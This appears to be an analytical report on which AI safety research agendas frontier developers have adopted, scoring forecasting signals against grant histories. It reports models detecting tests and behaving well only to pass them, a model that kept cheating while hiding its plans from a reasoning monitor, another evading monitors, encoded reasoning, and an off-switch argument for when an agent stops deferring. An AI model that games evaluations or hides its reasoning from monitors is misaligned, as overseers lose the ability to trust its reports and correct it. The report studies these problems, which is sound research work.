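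The essay also shows why it is hard to separate a public good from a recruiting tool. Amodei sets a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on it, and advertises jobs on Anthropic's team. He adds that Anthropic will try to use the work to gain a commercial advantage in industries that need to explain their decisions, such as mortgage lending, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest more themselves.

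Interpretability has sometimes reached the public directly. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers amplified the internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge, so it brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei called the demonstration "half a joke" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, but said it illustrated the method. Anthropic took the model down within days, and Fridman remarked that people already missed it.

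This kind of publicity drew criticism. *EIS XIII* (2024), a commentary on Anthropic's work, objected to illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations, and raised concerns about how the company promoted the research in the name of safety. Its author had predicted what Anthropic's paper would achieve. A prediction made with probability *p* earned 1 − *p* points if the paper achieved the predicted result and lost *p* points if it did not, so well-calibrated predictions should average zero. The paper scored −0.74, which means it achieved somewhat less than this sceptic had expected.

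Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed Anthropic's in both how it reported its work and what it studied. In an early progress update, the team credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration and listed scaling up the same technique, sparse autoencoders, among its main goals. OpenAI continued to do interpretability research after Olah left. Non-profits and universities took up the field too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and Northeastern University. The work suits grant-funded groups because much of it does not need the largest models and leads readily to papers, as Delaney and colleagues point out.

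### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A model's internal signals are hard to read because the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to untangle the mixture. It rebuilds a signal *x* from a long list of directions *d*, each of which ideally stands for one concept:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

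*b* is a constant and each *f* is the strength of one concept. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding *x* badly and for using many directions at once, so almost all the *f* values are zero for any given text. If the text is a question about San Francisco, the few nonzero values might stand for "question", "city" and "California". Anthropic used the method to find more than 30 million such concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion.

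DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well SAEs worked on the practical task of detecting that a user wants help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every internal signal, with probes that could use only a few of the SAE's directions. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would learn fewer accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets that included two new jailbreaks.

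- The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- A probe with a single SAE direction could not fit even the training examples.
- A probe with about 20 directions did well on familiar prompts and distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Extra training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE helped in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which the team then removed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could catch such faults about as well. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on that paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

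DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. Sam Marks, who had worked on exercises in auditing models, argued that even an SAE that separated every concept perfectly might not produce better probes, so the test was weak evidence about SAEs in particular. He thought that if simple methods win on a task, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole for that task. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that several failures had changed his mind, not just this one, and that the gap was too wide to ignore. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case in which they knew the true concepts, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

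The team went further at the end of 2025 and gave up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the new approach. Researchers choose a task on which they can measure success, try the simplest method first, and stop open-ended exploration if it yields nothing testable within a set period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. The team did not mind whether the result still counted as mechanistic interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older aim and points to that team's progress in finding simple circuits inside models.

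In early 2024, a forecaster could easily have predicted correctly that DeepMind would still have an interpretability team at the end of 2025, but wrongly predicted that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would still be its main method. A funder who had paid a university to improve SAEs for DeepMind's use would have cared much more about the second prediction.

### What reaches a pre-release audit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of interpretability skills being used before a release. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. It had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

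Anthropic's interpretability researchers dealt with this by steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it works. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains the recipe. The researchers recorded the signals for one prompt which told the model that it was in a test and for another which told it that it was talking to a real user. The difference between them gives a direction for "this is a test", and the researchers subtracted it from the signals during the evaluation:

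*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

adjusted signal = *h* − *k* × *v*

Here *h* is the model's internal signal and *k* sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8% of the time with the direction removed. DeepMind cautions that any such intervention can have side effects, so researchers must check that the new behaviour comes from the missing suspicion and not from damage to the model. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

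Interpretability tools have also helped in practice audits. Anthropic had one group plant a flaw in a model and asked others to find it. Amodei reports that several groups succeeded and that some made good use of interpretability tools. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had also done well in such an exercise. This fits Nanda's view that SAEs are good for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler tools once researchers know what they are looking for.

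### Papers without products

If recruiting value mainly produces teams and papers, interpretability should be strong at the lowest level of adoption and weak above it. All three companies have published on it. At the second level, use in testing, the Sonnet 4.5 audit is a clear case at one company. Whether interpretability has reached the third level depends on definitions. Anthropic's activation probes read internal signals from live conversations, but Marks argues that a probe that only classifies inputs should not count as interpretability, because it teaches nobody how the model works. Golden Gate Claude would also reach the third level on a literal reading, although it was a brief demonstration. Forecasters should specify whether each case counts when they word the question.

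Control shows the reverse pattern. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it from the three companies up to July 2024, yet by 2026 OpenAI was relying on isolation and monitoring for its own models. The two cases fit the hypothesis, but companies' secrecy about their defences could also explain the contrast. In a fair test, people would rate many research agendas for their appeal to job candidates without knowing what happened next, and researchers would then compare the ratings with the companies' papers on each agenda and their use of it.

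Until someone does that, recruiting value should change a forecast of publication substantially but a forecast of product use very little. Interpretability could still improve products indirectly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples in response to the complaint that the field has contributed little to AI's large gains. One is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, which led to better designs for another type of language model. But because such benefits come through general knowledge, they are very hard to forecast for a particular company and date.

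### Values and inside advocates

A company might also support research because its leaders care about the subject or because one influential person inside the company keeps arguing for it. Both explanations fit Anthropic just as well as the recruiting explanation does, but the three lead to different predictions.

If companies chose research mainly to recruit staff, they would do more appealing research when they had trouble hiring. DeepMind did the opposite when it restricted publication, and Anthropic kept funding interpretability while it was winning staff from everyone else. Values better explain why Anthropic funded it for four years without a commercial return. But Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis because it is unclear which research a company's values would lead it to choose, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes grow. Sharma's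 letter suggests the second concern was justified.

An inside advocate should matter most at the start. Olah took the programme with him from company to company, but OpenAI's work went on after he left, so others can continue what an advocate starts. At DeepMind, by contrast, Nanda and his colleagues changed the team's methods after their own tests went badly. An advocate less interested in contrary evidence might have kept SAEs for years. When a method depends on one person, a forecaster should ask who would defend its budget if that person left, especially when predicting whether a developer will keep the method in later models.

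### Cautious and reckless developers

Some people in the AI safety community conclude from these differences between companies that more safety research could leave the leading developer less careful than before, unless a law makes everyone run the same checks. Cautious developers would adopt each new safety method and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore it and move ahead. Better models would then attract more investment and speed up research, so the lead would grow. Suppose a cautious developer takes seven months to release a model and a reckless one takes six. If outside researchers show that three more months of checks are necessary, and only the cautious developer runs them, the gap grows from one month to four.

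The argument depends on caution costing more than it earns. The Pentagon dispute supports this, since the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the dispute helped Anthropic recruit, and its chatbot reached the top of Apple's download chart. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has also found that its focus on safety helps it win large business customers. The argument is weaker for methods such as probes, which add little expense or delay. It is strongest for methods with a high alignment tax and benefits that neither customers nor job candidates can see.

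The labels can also change. OpenAI's staff say they changed its stance on regulation, and Anthropic has loosened a safety policy. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be safer. DeepMind's decision to follow Anthropic in studying SAEs looks like such a race, but in research.

Differences between developers matter most when a forecasting question requires more than one of them to adopt a method. Suppose that a method's main benefit is reputation, and that one cautious developer has a 60% chance of using it in testing while two others have a 10% chance each. If these chances are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one developer will use it, but only a 12% chance that at least two will. A forecaster who gave all three the average chance of 27% would estimate an 18% chance that at least two will use it.

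## What funders backed and what developers took up

Past grants can help test the four signals. Open Philanthropy has funded work on AI risk since 2015 and has published its reasons for many grants, so forecasters can compare what it wrote at the time with what developers later did. One difficulty is that it seldom recorded whether it expected developers to use the research.

### What the funder wrote at the time

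In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The aim was to establish AI safety as an academic field. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The write-up includes no expectation that a developer would use the centre's research. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome could reveal little about the forecaster's skill. In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $12 million over another five years.

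The funder also gave $500,000 in 2016 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose main agenda was agent foundations, a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. One problem in this agenda was how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that take too long to check. For example, a program that has not computed the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give a 10% chance to the digit being 7. Standard probability theory rules out this answer because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's solution, logical induction, treats probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk.

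Open Philanthropy examined this agenda unusually closely. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed recent results, and one program officer spent about 100 hours on the agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgment is the closest thing to a forecast about a method in the early documents.

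Some of those advisers later influenced what developers did. Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who were among the reviewers, co-founded Anthropic, and Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's work on RLHF. Partly for that reason, their scepticism was a better guide to uptake than an outsider's would have been.

The grants to MIRI still grew. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million after a respected machine-learning researcher praised logical induction (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). General grants in 2019 and 2020 brought the total to about $14.6 million. The funder remained sceptical but thought the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In terms of the grant formula, the case for the grants rested on a large benefit (*B*), not a high chance of adoption.

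The largest early grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected more from the partnership than from "supporting any particular line of research". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where he saw promising work. Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did, but it named no method for doing so. OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on RLHF three months after the grant, too soon for the grant to have prompted it.

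In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave $525,000 to Ought, a new non-profit that studied how to divide reasoning among people and machines. The funder planned to ask about hiring, research progress, testing, and whether other researchers had noticed or built on the work, but none of its questions mentioned AI companies. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists later grants of $1 million and $1.59 million. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the $1.59 million grant as $1.33 million. Good Ventures is Open Philanthropy's largest financial partner, so another donor may have paid the difference.

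### Grants for adversarial robustness

Around 2021, the funder supported university research on adversarial robustness, which studies small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model fail. For example, an attacker might alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mistakes a panda for another animal. The standard defence trains the model on the worst change an attacker could make:

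training goal = minimise over models the average of [ the largest loss over small changes to the input ]

The search for the worst change adds a lot of computation to training. If the simulated attacker takes seven steps to find it, each training update needs about eight passes through the model instead of one.

The largest of these grants, $1.43 million over three years, went to Aleksander Madry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Open Philanthropy described the research as "a means to improve AI safety". It gave the same rationale for grants of about $330,000 each to Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon, David Wagner at Berkeley and Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford. At the University of Tübingen, Wieland Brendel received $590,000 and Matthias Hein received $300,000. These six grants total about $3.3 million. A further $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's work at Tübingen may be an earlier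 record of Brendel's grant, since the amounts and subject are similar. Open Philanthropy stated no expectation about developers in these short descriptions.

### The calls of 2021 and 2025

In its 2021 RFP, the funder moved from supporting organisations to describing research directions. Beckstead and Bergal invited proposals of up to $1 million for up to two years in four areas:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as reward hacking
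- techniques for enhancing human feedback
- interpretability
- truthful and honest AI.

Their descriptions of these areas do not forecast that developers will use the results. They do address competitiveness, suggesting that research on honest AI could teach people how to avoid failures "while staying competitive and performant". Cotra, who wrote about the human-feedback direction, was more explicit about the commercial problem. She warned that if human raters penalised every action they could not understand, the resulting models would be less valuable and "may be outcompeted by models trained with outcome metrics like profit". This early statement of the alignment tax predicts when developers would reject a method, but not that they would accept one.

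There are three published totals for this call because the funder kept revising its record of the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the earliest, $14.5 million, which Open Philanthropy had raised to $15.7 million by March 2024. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives $16.6 million after an update in May 2025. Surya Ganguli, Daniel Kang and David Krueger had joined the list of recipients by 2024, and Yonatan Belinkov by 2025, while four individuals without a university affiliation were no longer listed. For comparisons with developers' behaviour, the first figure shows what the funder had committed in 2022 and the last shows the size of the programme.

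The stated aims of the 2025 call, which offered $40 million across 21 areas, were to support safety techniques for AI agents near human level and techniques that might still work on far more capable systems. Open Philanthropy presented the list as areas its evaluators knew well, did not claim they were the most important, and gave no probability of uptake for any of them. The longer guide comes close to doing so in two places. It suggests that a developer could perhaps remove a model's knowledge of virology, without saying how likely this is. Open Philanthropy also used a forecast of improvement by default to decide what to leave out, preferring research on competent misbehaviour because "we expect incompetent failures to resolve over time" as developers improve their models.

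### Sorting the bets

Given the record, a bet counts as expected only if the funder wrote that developers would probably use the method. If the funder wrote nothing about adoption, the bet counts as unexpected, although staff may have privately hoped developers would use the method. Adoption here means use in testing or beyond by at least one frontier developer.

- Expected and adopted: none.
- Expected and ignored: none.
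- Unexpected and adopted: RLHF, adversarial training, interpretability, tests of dangerous abilities, control, activation probes and monitoring of models' written reasoning.
- Neither expected nor adopted: agent foundations, assistance games, supervision of reasoning steps and debate.

Because two groups are empty, the documents cannot show whether the funder was good at forecasting uptake. They can show how the methods would have looked to someone using the four signals at the time of funding. Assistance games, the supervision of reasoning steps and the monitoring of written reasoning had very different outcomes, and each had a different obstacle or advantage.

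### Assistance games

Researchers at CHAI modelled an AI system and a person as players in an "assistance game". Both are rewarded for meeting the person's goals, but only the person knows what those goals are. The AI system considers several possible goals and treats the person's requests and corrections as evidence about which are right, whereas an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning pursues a fixed reward.

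Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell explained the appeal in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent is considering an action whose value to the person, *u*, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person stop it. A person who knows *u* will allow the action only if it is positive, so:

value of acting = average of *u*

value of deferring = average of max(*u*, 0)

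Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and deferring is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when it would be bad. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If the person makes the wrong call 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 4, but at 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to act without deferring.

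The same calculation made the idea hard to use. The agent has to plan a whole conversation while keeping track of its uncertainty about the person's goals, and the number of possible goals grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about what a user wants already give 1,024 combinations. RLHF borrows the idea of learning preferences from people but drops the uncertainty, because training treats the reward model's score as correct.

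Developers can also get part of the benefit of assistance games more easily. If raters reward a chatbot for asking clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, it will ask more of them without any game theory. By the product-reliability checklist, this patch may be good enough. The training methods that Anthropic has disclosed for Claude do not include assistance games. This is evidence of low uptake but doesn't prove it, because public disclosure is incomplete.

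### Ought and the supervision of reasoning steps

Ought studied factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into parts that a worker can answer while seeing little of the whole. If the question is whether a drug trial supports its conclusion, one worker could check whether there was a comparison group, another how many patients dropped out, and a third whether the researchers reported the outcome they had planned to measure. People may be able to judge each part even when nobody could reliably judge the whole answer.

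The same idea suggests training models by rewarding each sound step instead of the final result. If a solution has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. Training on outcomes gives one score for all ten steps, so when a solution fails, the score doesn't show which step went wrong. A solution with a bad step that reaches the right answer by luck also gets a full score. Supervising the process avoids both problems, but it requires about ten judgements where outcome training needs one.

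In 2018, little suggested that developers would adopt this research. Language models could not yet write ten coherent steps of reasoning, so customers had no faulty steps to complain about. Having people judge every step looked expensive, and no law required it. Open Philanthropy did not expect many academic papers from the first grant, which limited the grant's value for recruiting.

Frontier developers came to the idea later. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to maths problems. They trained one reward model on those labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, against 72% for the model trained on final answers. The paper is evidence of publication, the lowest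 level on the adoption scale, but it does not show that OpenAI trained a released model this way.

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model gives the most useful evidence against wider use. The company tried a reward model that graded individual reasoning steps and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether an intermediate step was right. They also warned that a model would learn to exploit the grader. R1 learned mainly from checks on final answers, which software could run at very large scale.

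The adoption scale has no level for a method that a developer tested and rejected, but a forecaster should treat such a result as stronger evidence than the absence of any report. Step supervision also shows that a method can work in a published experiment and still lose to a cheaper one. Many maths problems have answers that a computer can check, so developers had less need for human labels on each step. The case for supervising steps remains stronger where nobody can check the outcome, as with long-term research advice, but developers also have less data there to show that the extra labels help.

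Ought itself shifted towards applications and built Elicit, an AI research assistant that became a separate company in 2023. The original grant write-up had anticipated this shift, so a funder could call it a success by Ought's own plans, but not if they were interested in frontier training methods.

### Monitoring what models write while they reason

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate reasoning at length before it answers. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of deception or cheating. For example, a coding agent that cheats on its tests may claim success in its final message while its reasoning contains the plan to cheat, giving the monitor evidence that the code alone might not provide.

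This method could not spread until models wrote useful reasoning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the accompanying system card described experiments with a monitor that read the model's reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI was therefore using the method in testing before Open Philanthropy called for work on it in early 2025, which suggests adoption by default.

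The signals were favourable by then. Reward hacking in code is a product fault, so a method that catches it helps the developer's business. The method is also cheap, because the model has already written the text. Suppose a model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning at $10 per million tokens and a smaller model reads them at $0.25 per million. The reasoning costs 4 cents and the check costs a tenth of a cent, an overhead of 2.5%. (The prices are illustrative.)

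OpenAI's account of how it monitored its frontier models in late 2026 is evidence of the third level of adoption at one developer, although the company does not say that every monitor reads the reasoning. A stricter forecaster would record the second level, use in testing, until a system card describes the monitor being used on a released model.

Inexpensive monitoring of a model's reasoning has a weakness that developers' incentives may not lead them to fix. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat continued to cheat but stopped stating its plans. A developer that trains on what the monitor finds can therefore make the monitor ineffective. A model might also learn to use ordinary words with a private meaning.

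Open Philanthropy starred this second problem, which it called encoded reasoning, and asked researchers to find out when it occurs and how to detect it. It did not star a related area, training small models that put more of their reasoning into words, and it set a high bar for new architectures that would make reasoning easier to read. Research on encoded reasoning seems a better use of outside money than another monitor, because a developer will build a monitor that is useful today but has less reason to publish evidence that its monitor might stop working. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading some monitors of its reasoning makes this research more relevant than it looked in 2025.

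### The signals as they looked then

The table applies the four signals to the methods above and to RLHF, interpretability, debate and watermarking, which were covered earlier. Watermarking was not one of Open Philanthropy's bets, but it is included as a test of legal demand. A plus means that a forecaster at that date could reasonably have read the signal as favourable, and a minus means that it was unfavourable or absent. The entries are judgements. The last column gives the highest level of adoption that public evidence supports for any frontier developer, on a scale from 1 (published) to 4 (kept in later models).

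| Agenda | Date of reading | Product reliability | Low cost | Legal demand | Recruiting value | Level by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2016 | − | − | − | − | 1 at most |
| Assistance games | 2016 | − | − | − | + | 1 at most |
| RLHF | 2017 | − | − | − | + | 4 |
| Supervising reasoning steps | 2018 | − | − | − | − | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 2021 | − | − | − | + | 3 |
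| Interpretability | 2021 | − | − | − | + | 2 |
| Text watermarking | 2024 | − | + | + | − | 3 (Google) |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | 2024 | − | + | + | − | 2 |
| Debate | 2025 | − | − | − | − | 1 |
| Control | 2025 | − | + | + | − | 3 |
| Monitoring written reasoning | 2025 | + | + | − | − | 3 |
| Activation probes | 2025 | − | + | − | − | 3 |

Adversarial training gets a minus for cost because searching for attacks is expensive and because Tsipras, Madry and colleagues had shown that it can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. It gets a plus for recruiting because it was a popular academic subject. The scores in this row are for the general approach, not the techniques that the grants paid for, because developers now train language models on hostile prompts, whereas the work on images that made the approach popular used altered pixels.

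Of the work it has funded, Open Philanthropy most clearly claims success for tests of dangerous abilities. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Open Philanthropy, reports that two benchmarks the funder supported, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, are now part of the testing of frontier models before release. The article also credits the funder's support for Redwood Research, which developed much of the control agenda, with work now under way at UK AISI. It lists no training method that a developer adopted because of a grant.

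A signal scores a hit for a method if it has a plus and the method reached level 2 or higher, or a minus and the method did not. Cost scores 9 hits out of 12, legal demand 7, recruiting value 6 and product reliability 5. Eight of the twelve methods reached level 2 or higher, so predicting adoption every time would have scored 8 hits, one fewer than cost but more than any other signal.

If the threshold is level 3, six methods count as adopted. Cost still scores 9, legal demand and product reliability score 7 each, and recruiting value scores 6. Changing the rating of a single method can alter these scores. If monitoring of written reasoning has reached only level 2, cost and legal demand tie at 8, only one more than always predicting "no" would score.

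The timing of each signal's hits matters more than its total. The cost signal was negative throughout the six rows from 2016 to 2021 and scored 3 hits, compared with 6 in the six later rows. A developer's cost becomes clear once someone has built a working prototype, and by then adoption may be only a year or two away. Recruiting value was the reverse, with 5 hits in the early rows and 1 in the later ones. When a method is new and its cost is unknown, researchers' enthusiasm may be the only informative signal.

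A forecaster who waited until early 2021 to assess RLHF would have seen an obvious product fault and small data requirements, and could have changed two minuses to pluses. Product reliability would then have scored 6, and cost would have scored 10 at the level-2 threshold. But a funder who waited that long would have been supporting work that OpenAI was already doing for its customers.

Combining the signals appears to predict adoption much better. A rule that predicts adoption whenever at least one signal is positive gets 11 of the 12 rows right at level 2, missing only assistance games, and 9 right at level 3. If the level 2 outcomes were shuffled at random among the rows, all eight adopted methods would fall among the nine with a plus in only 9 of 495 arrangements, or about 2%. But the signs were filled in with the outcomes already known, so a small unconscious preference for plausible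 explanations could have produced the same result.

### How far to trust the counts

Twelve rows are too few to separate the signals. Legal demand and cost would tie if legal demand had one more hit and cost had one fewer, and a single contested entry can change a signal's count by one. For example, the final version of the EU code lists transparency of a model's reasoning among its emerging mitigations. It appeared in July 2025, three months after Open Philanthropy's call closed. A forecaster who scored the signals that summer could have given reasoning monitoring a plus for legal demand, which would have raised legal demand's score at level 2 to 8.

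The choice of rows is a larger problem. People remember methods that developers adopted or that prominent researchers promoted, so the table probably leaves out many small grants that led nowhere. That makes the share of adopted methods (8 of 12) far too high to use as a base rate for new research. The 2021 call alone had 24 recipients on both its first and its latest lists, and most of their projects never became a named method that a forecaster could look for in a system card. "Truthful and honest AI" cannot be a row because it names a goal that developers pursue in many ways.

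Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a developer could be using supervision of reasoning steps without disclosing it. The levels in the table are therefore minimums. The error is probably larger for training methods than for tests, because developers publish test results in system cards and have more reason to keep training recipes secret. Correcting for this could show that some predictions based on cost that now look correct were wrong, since methods that looked expensive would turn out to be in use.

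A better test would fix the entries in advance. The outcome is still uncertain for several areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, such as robust unlearning and estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour. Someone could give each area four signs and a probability of reaching level 3 by 2029, have a second person do the same without seeing the first set, and publish both. The sample would still be small, but nobody could adjust the signs to fit the outcomes.

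Low uptake is also a poor measure of whether the early grants succeeded, because Open Philanthropy mostly had other aims. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, recall that it began by funding academic research, new institutions and specialist training because it saw few obvious interventions. It deliberately supported people who disagreed about the risks and how to reduce them. Grants chosen this way should produce many methods that no developer uses.

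Some of its influence reached developers through people instead. Open Philanthropy reports that alumni of a training programme it supports, MATS, work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several grantees and their colleagues also moved into the companies or took on oversight roles there:

- Aleksander Madry joined OpenAI and led its team on catastrophic risks.
- Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board, where he chairs the committee on safety and security.
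- Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, went to Google DeepMind to lead work on safety and alignment.
- Samuel Bowman, who received money under the 2021 call, joined Anthropic.

A researcher who moves to a developer brings skills and judgement, but may stop using the funded method. Dragan helped to develop assistance games, but her move to DeepMind is not evidence that DeepMind uses them. A funder who wants to change what developers do should therefore forecast separately whether a developer will use the method and whether it will hire the people who know it.

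## A written forecast from 2024, scored against what happened

Open Philanthropy seldom recorded whether it expected developers to use the research it funded. In September 2024, however, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams published an explicit forecast, with reasons, of which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would pursue over the next few years. Their forecast concerns research, the lowest level on the adoption scale, and enough time has passed to score most of it.

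### What the study counted and predicted

Delaney and colleagues assigned each of 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 to the best-fitting of eleven categories.

| Category | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Lasts |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Lasts |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Lasts |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Lasts |
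| Power-seeking (whether models try to gain resources or control) | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design (AI that is safe by construction) | 2 | 3% | Little change |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | 0% | Little change |
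| Control | 0 | 0% | Grows somewhat, if outsiders show promise |

"Lasts" is a weak claim, because the team mostly saw no incentive that would greatly reduce research in these four categories. They gave no probabilities for any category.

The predictions are based on three incentives. The first is the company's reputation among customers, the public and job candidates. The second is regulation, because the research might help a company comply with rules or might provoke new ones. The third is the research's usefulness for improving the company's products. The forecast leaves out company values.

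They did not treat cost as a separate incentive either. They counted some drawbacks under usefulness, such as the capability lost if developers stop a model from pursuing goals too persistently. But they did not systematically compare computing or staff time, so two categories with the same benefits would look equally attractive even if one needed more of either.

The shares are uncertain. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the study had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the missing papers fell outside the study's search rules. The study did count Anthropic's informal interpretability updates, because Anthropic's website called them papers. Interpretability's 24% share therefore depends partly on what each company calls a paper.

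### A second count of company research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected a wider set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research with help from OpenAI models, which also sorted them into eight categories. They split credit for each paper by authorship, so a company with two of ten authors got a fifth of a paper.

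One study found that companies were increasingly concentrating their research on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses or harms after release, such as medical advice, misinformation or persuasion. Research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent".

Strauss and colleagues think their results broadly confirm the 2024 study, but the two counts are not independent. The newer count reuses the 2024 study's lists of Anthropic and OpenAI papers, and only the last eight months of its data fall after that study's cut-off. It also puts human feedback, deception and power-seeking in a single alignment category, so it cannot show whether one topic's share grew while another's fell.

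Both counts depend on how much companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues saw a particularly steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. In late 2025, by contrast, OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research, which OpenAI's *Hello World* describes as a place for work the company would not otherwise have published. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of the alignment team recalled finding more safety research inside OpenAI than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. A forecaster who counted OpenAI's posts before and after the launch would see growth even if the amount of research had stayed the same.

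### Model organisms

Delaney and colleagues gave several reasons for companies to avoid research on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a harmful trait. Customers would not care about the work, and it would do little for products. Headlines about deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the results could invite regulation and lawsuits. They added, however, that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it.

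Anthropic did continue its research on model organisms, which are models that researchers have given a harmful trait, such as a hidden objective, a habit of lying or a drive to sabotage the company. Its Alignment Science Blog lists 60 pieces of research from October 2024 to July 2026, leaving out announcements, and at least seven of them describe experiments on such models. Two of the 15 entries from before August 2024 also do. The share is about the same in both periods (12% and 13%), so this research grew roughly in proportion to the blog, which also includes short notes that might not have counted as papers in 2024.

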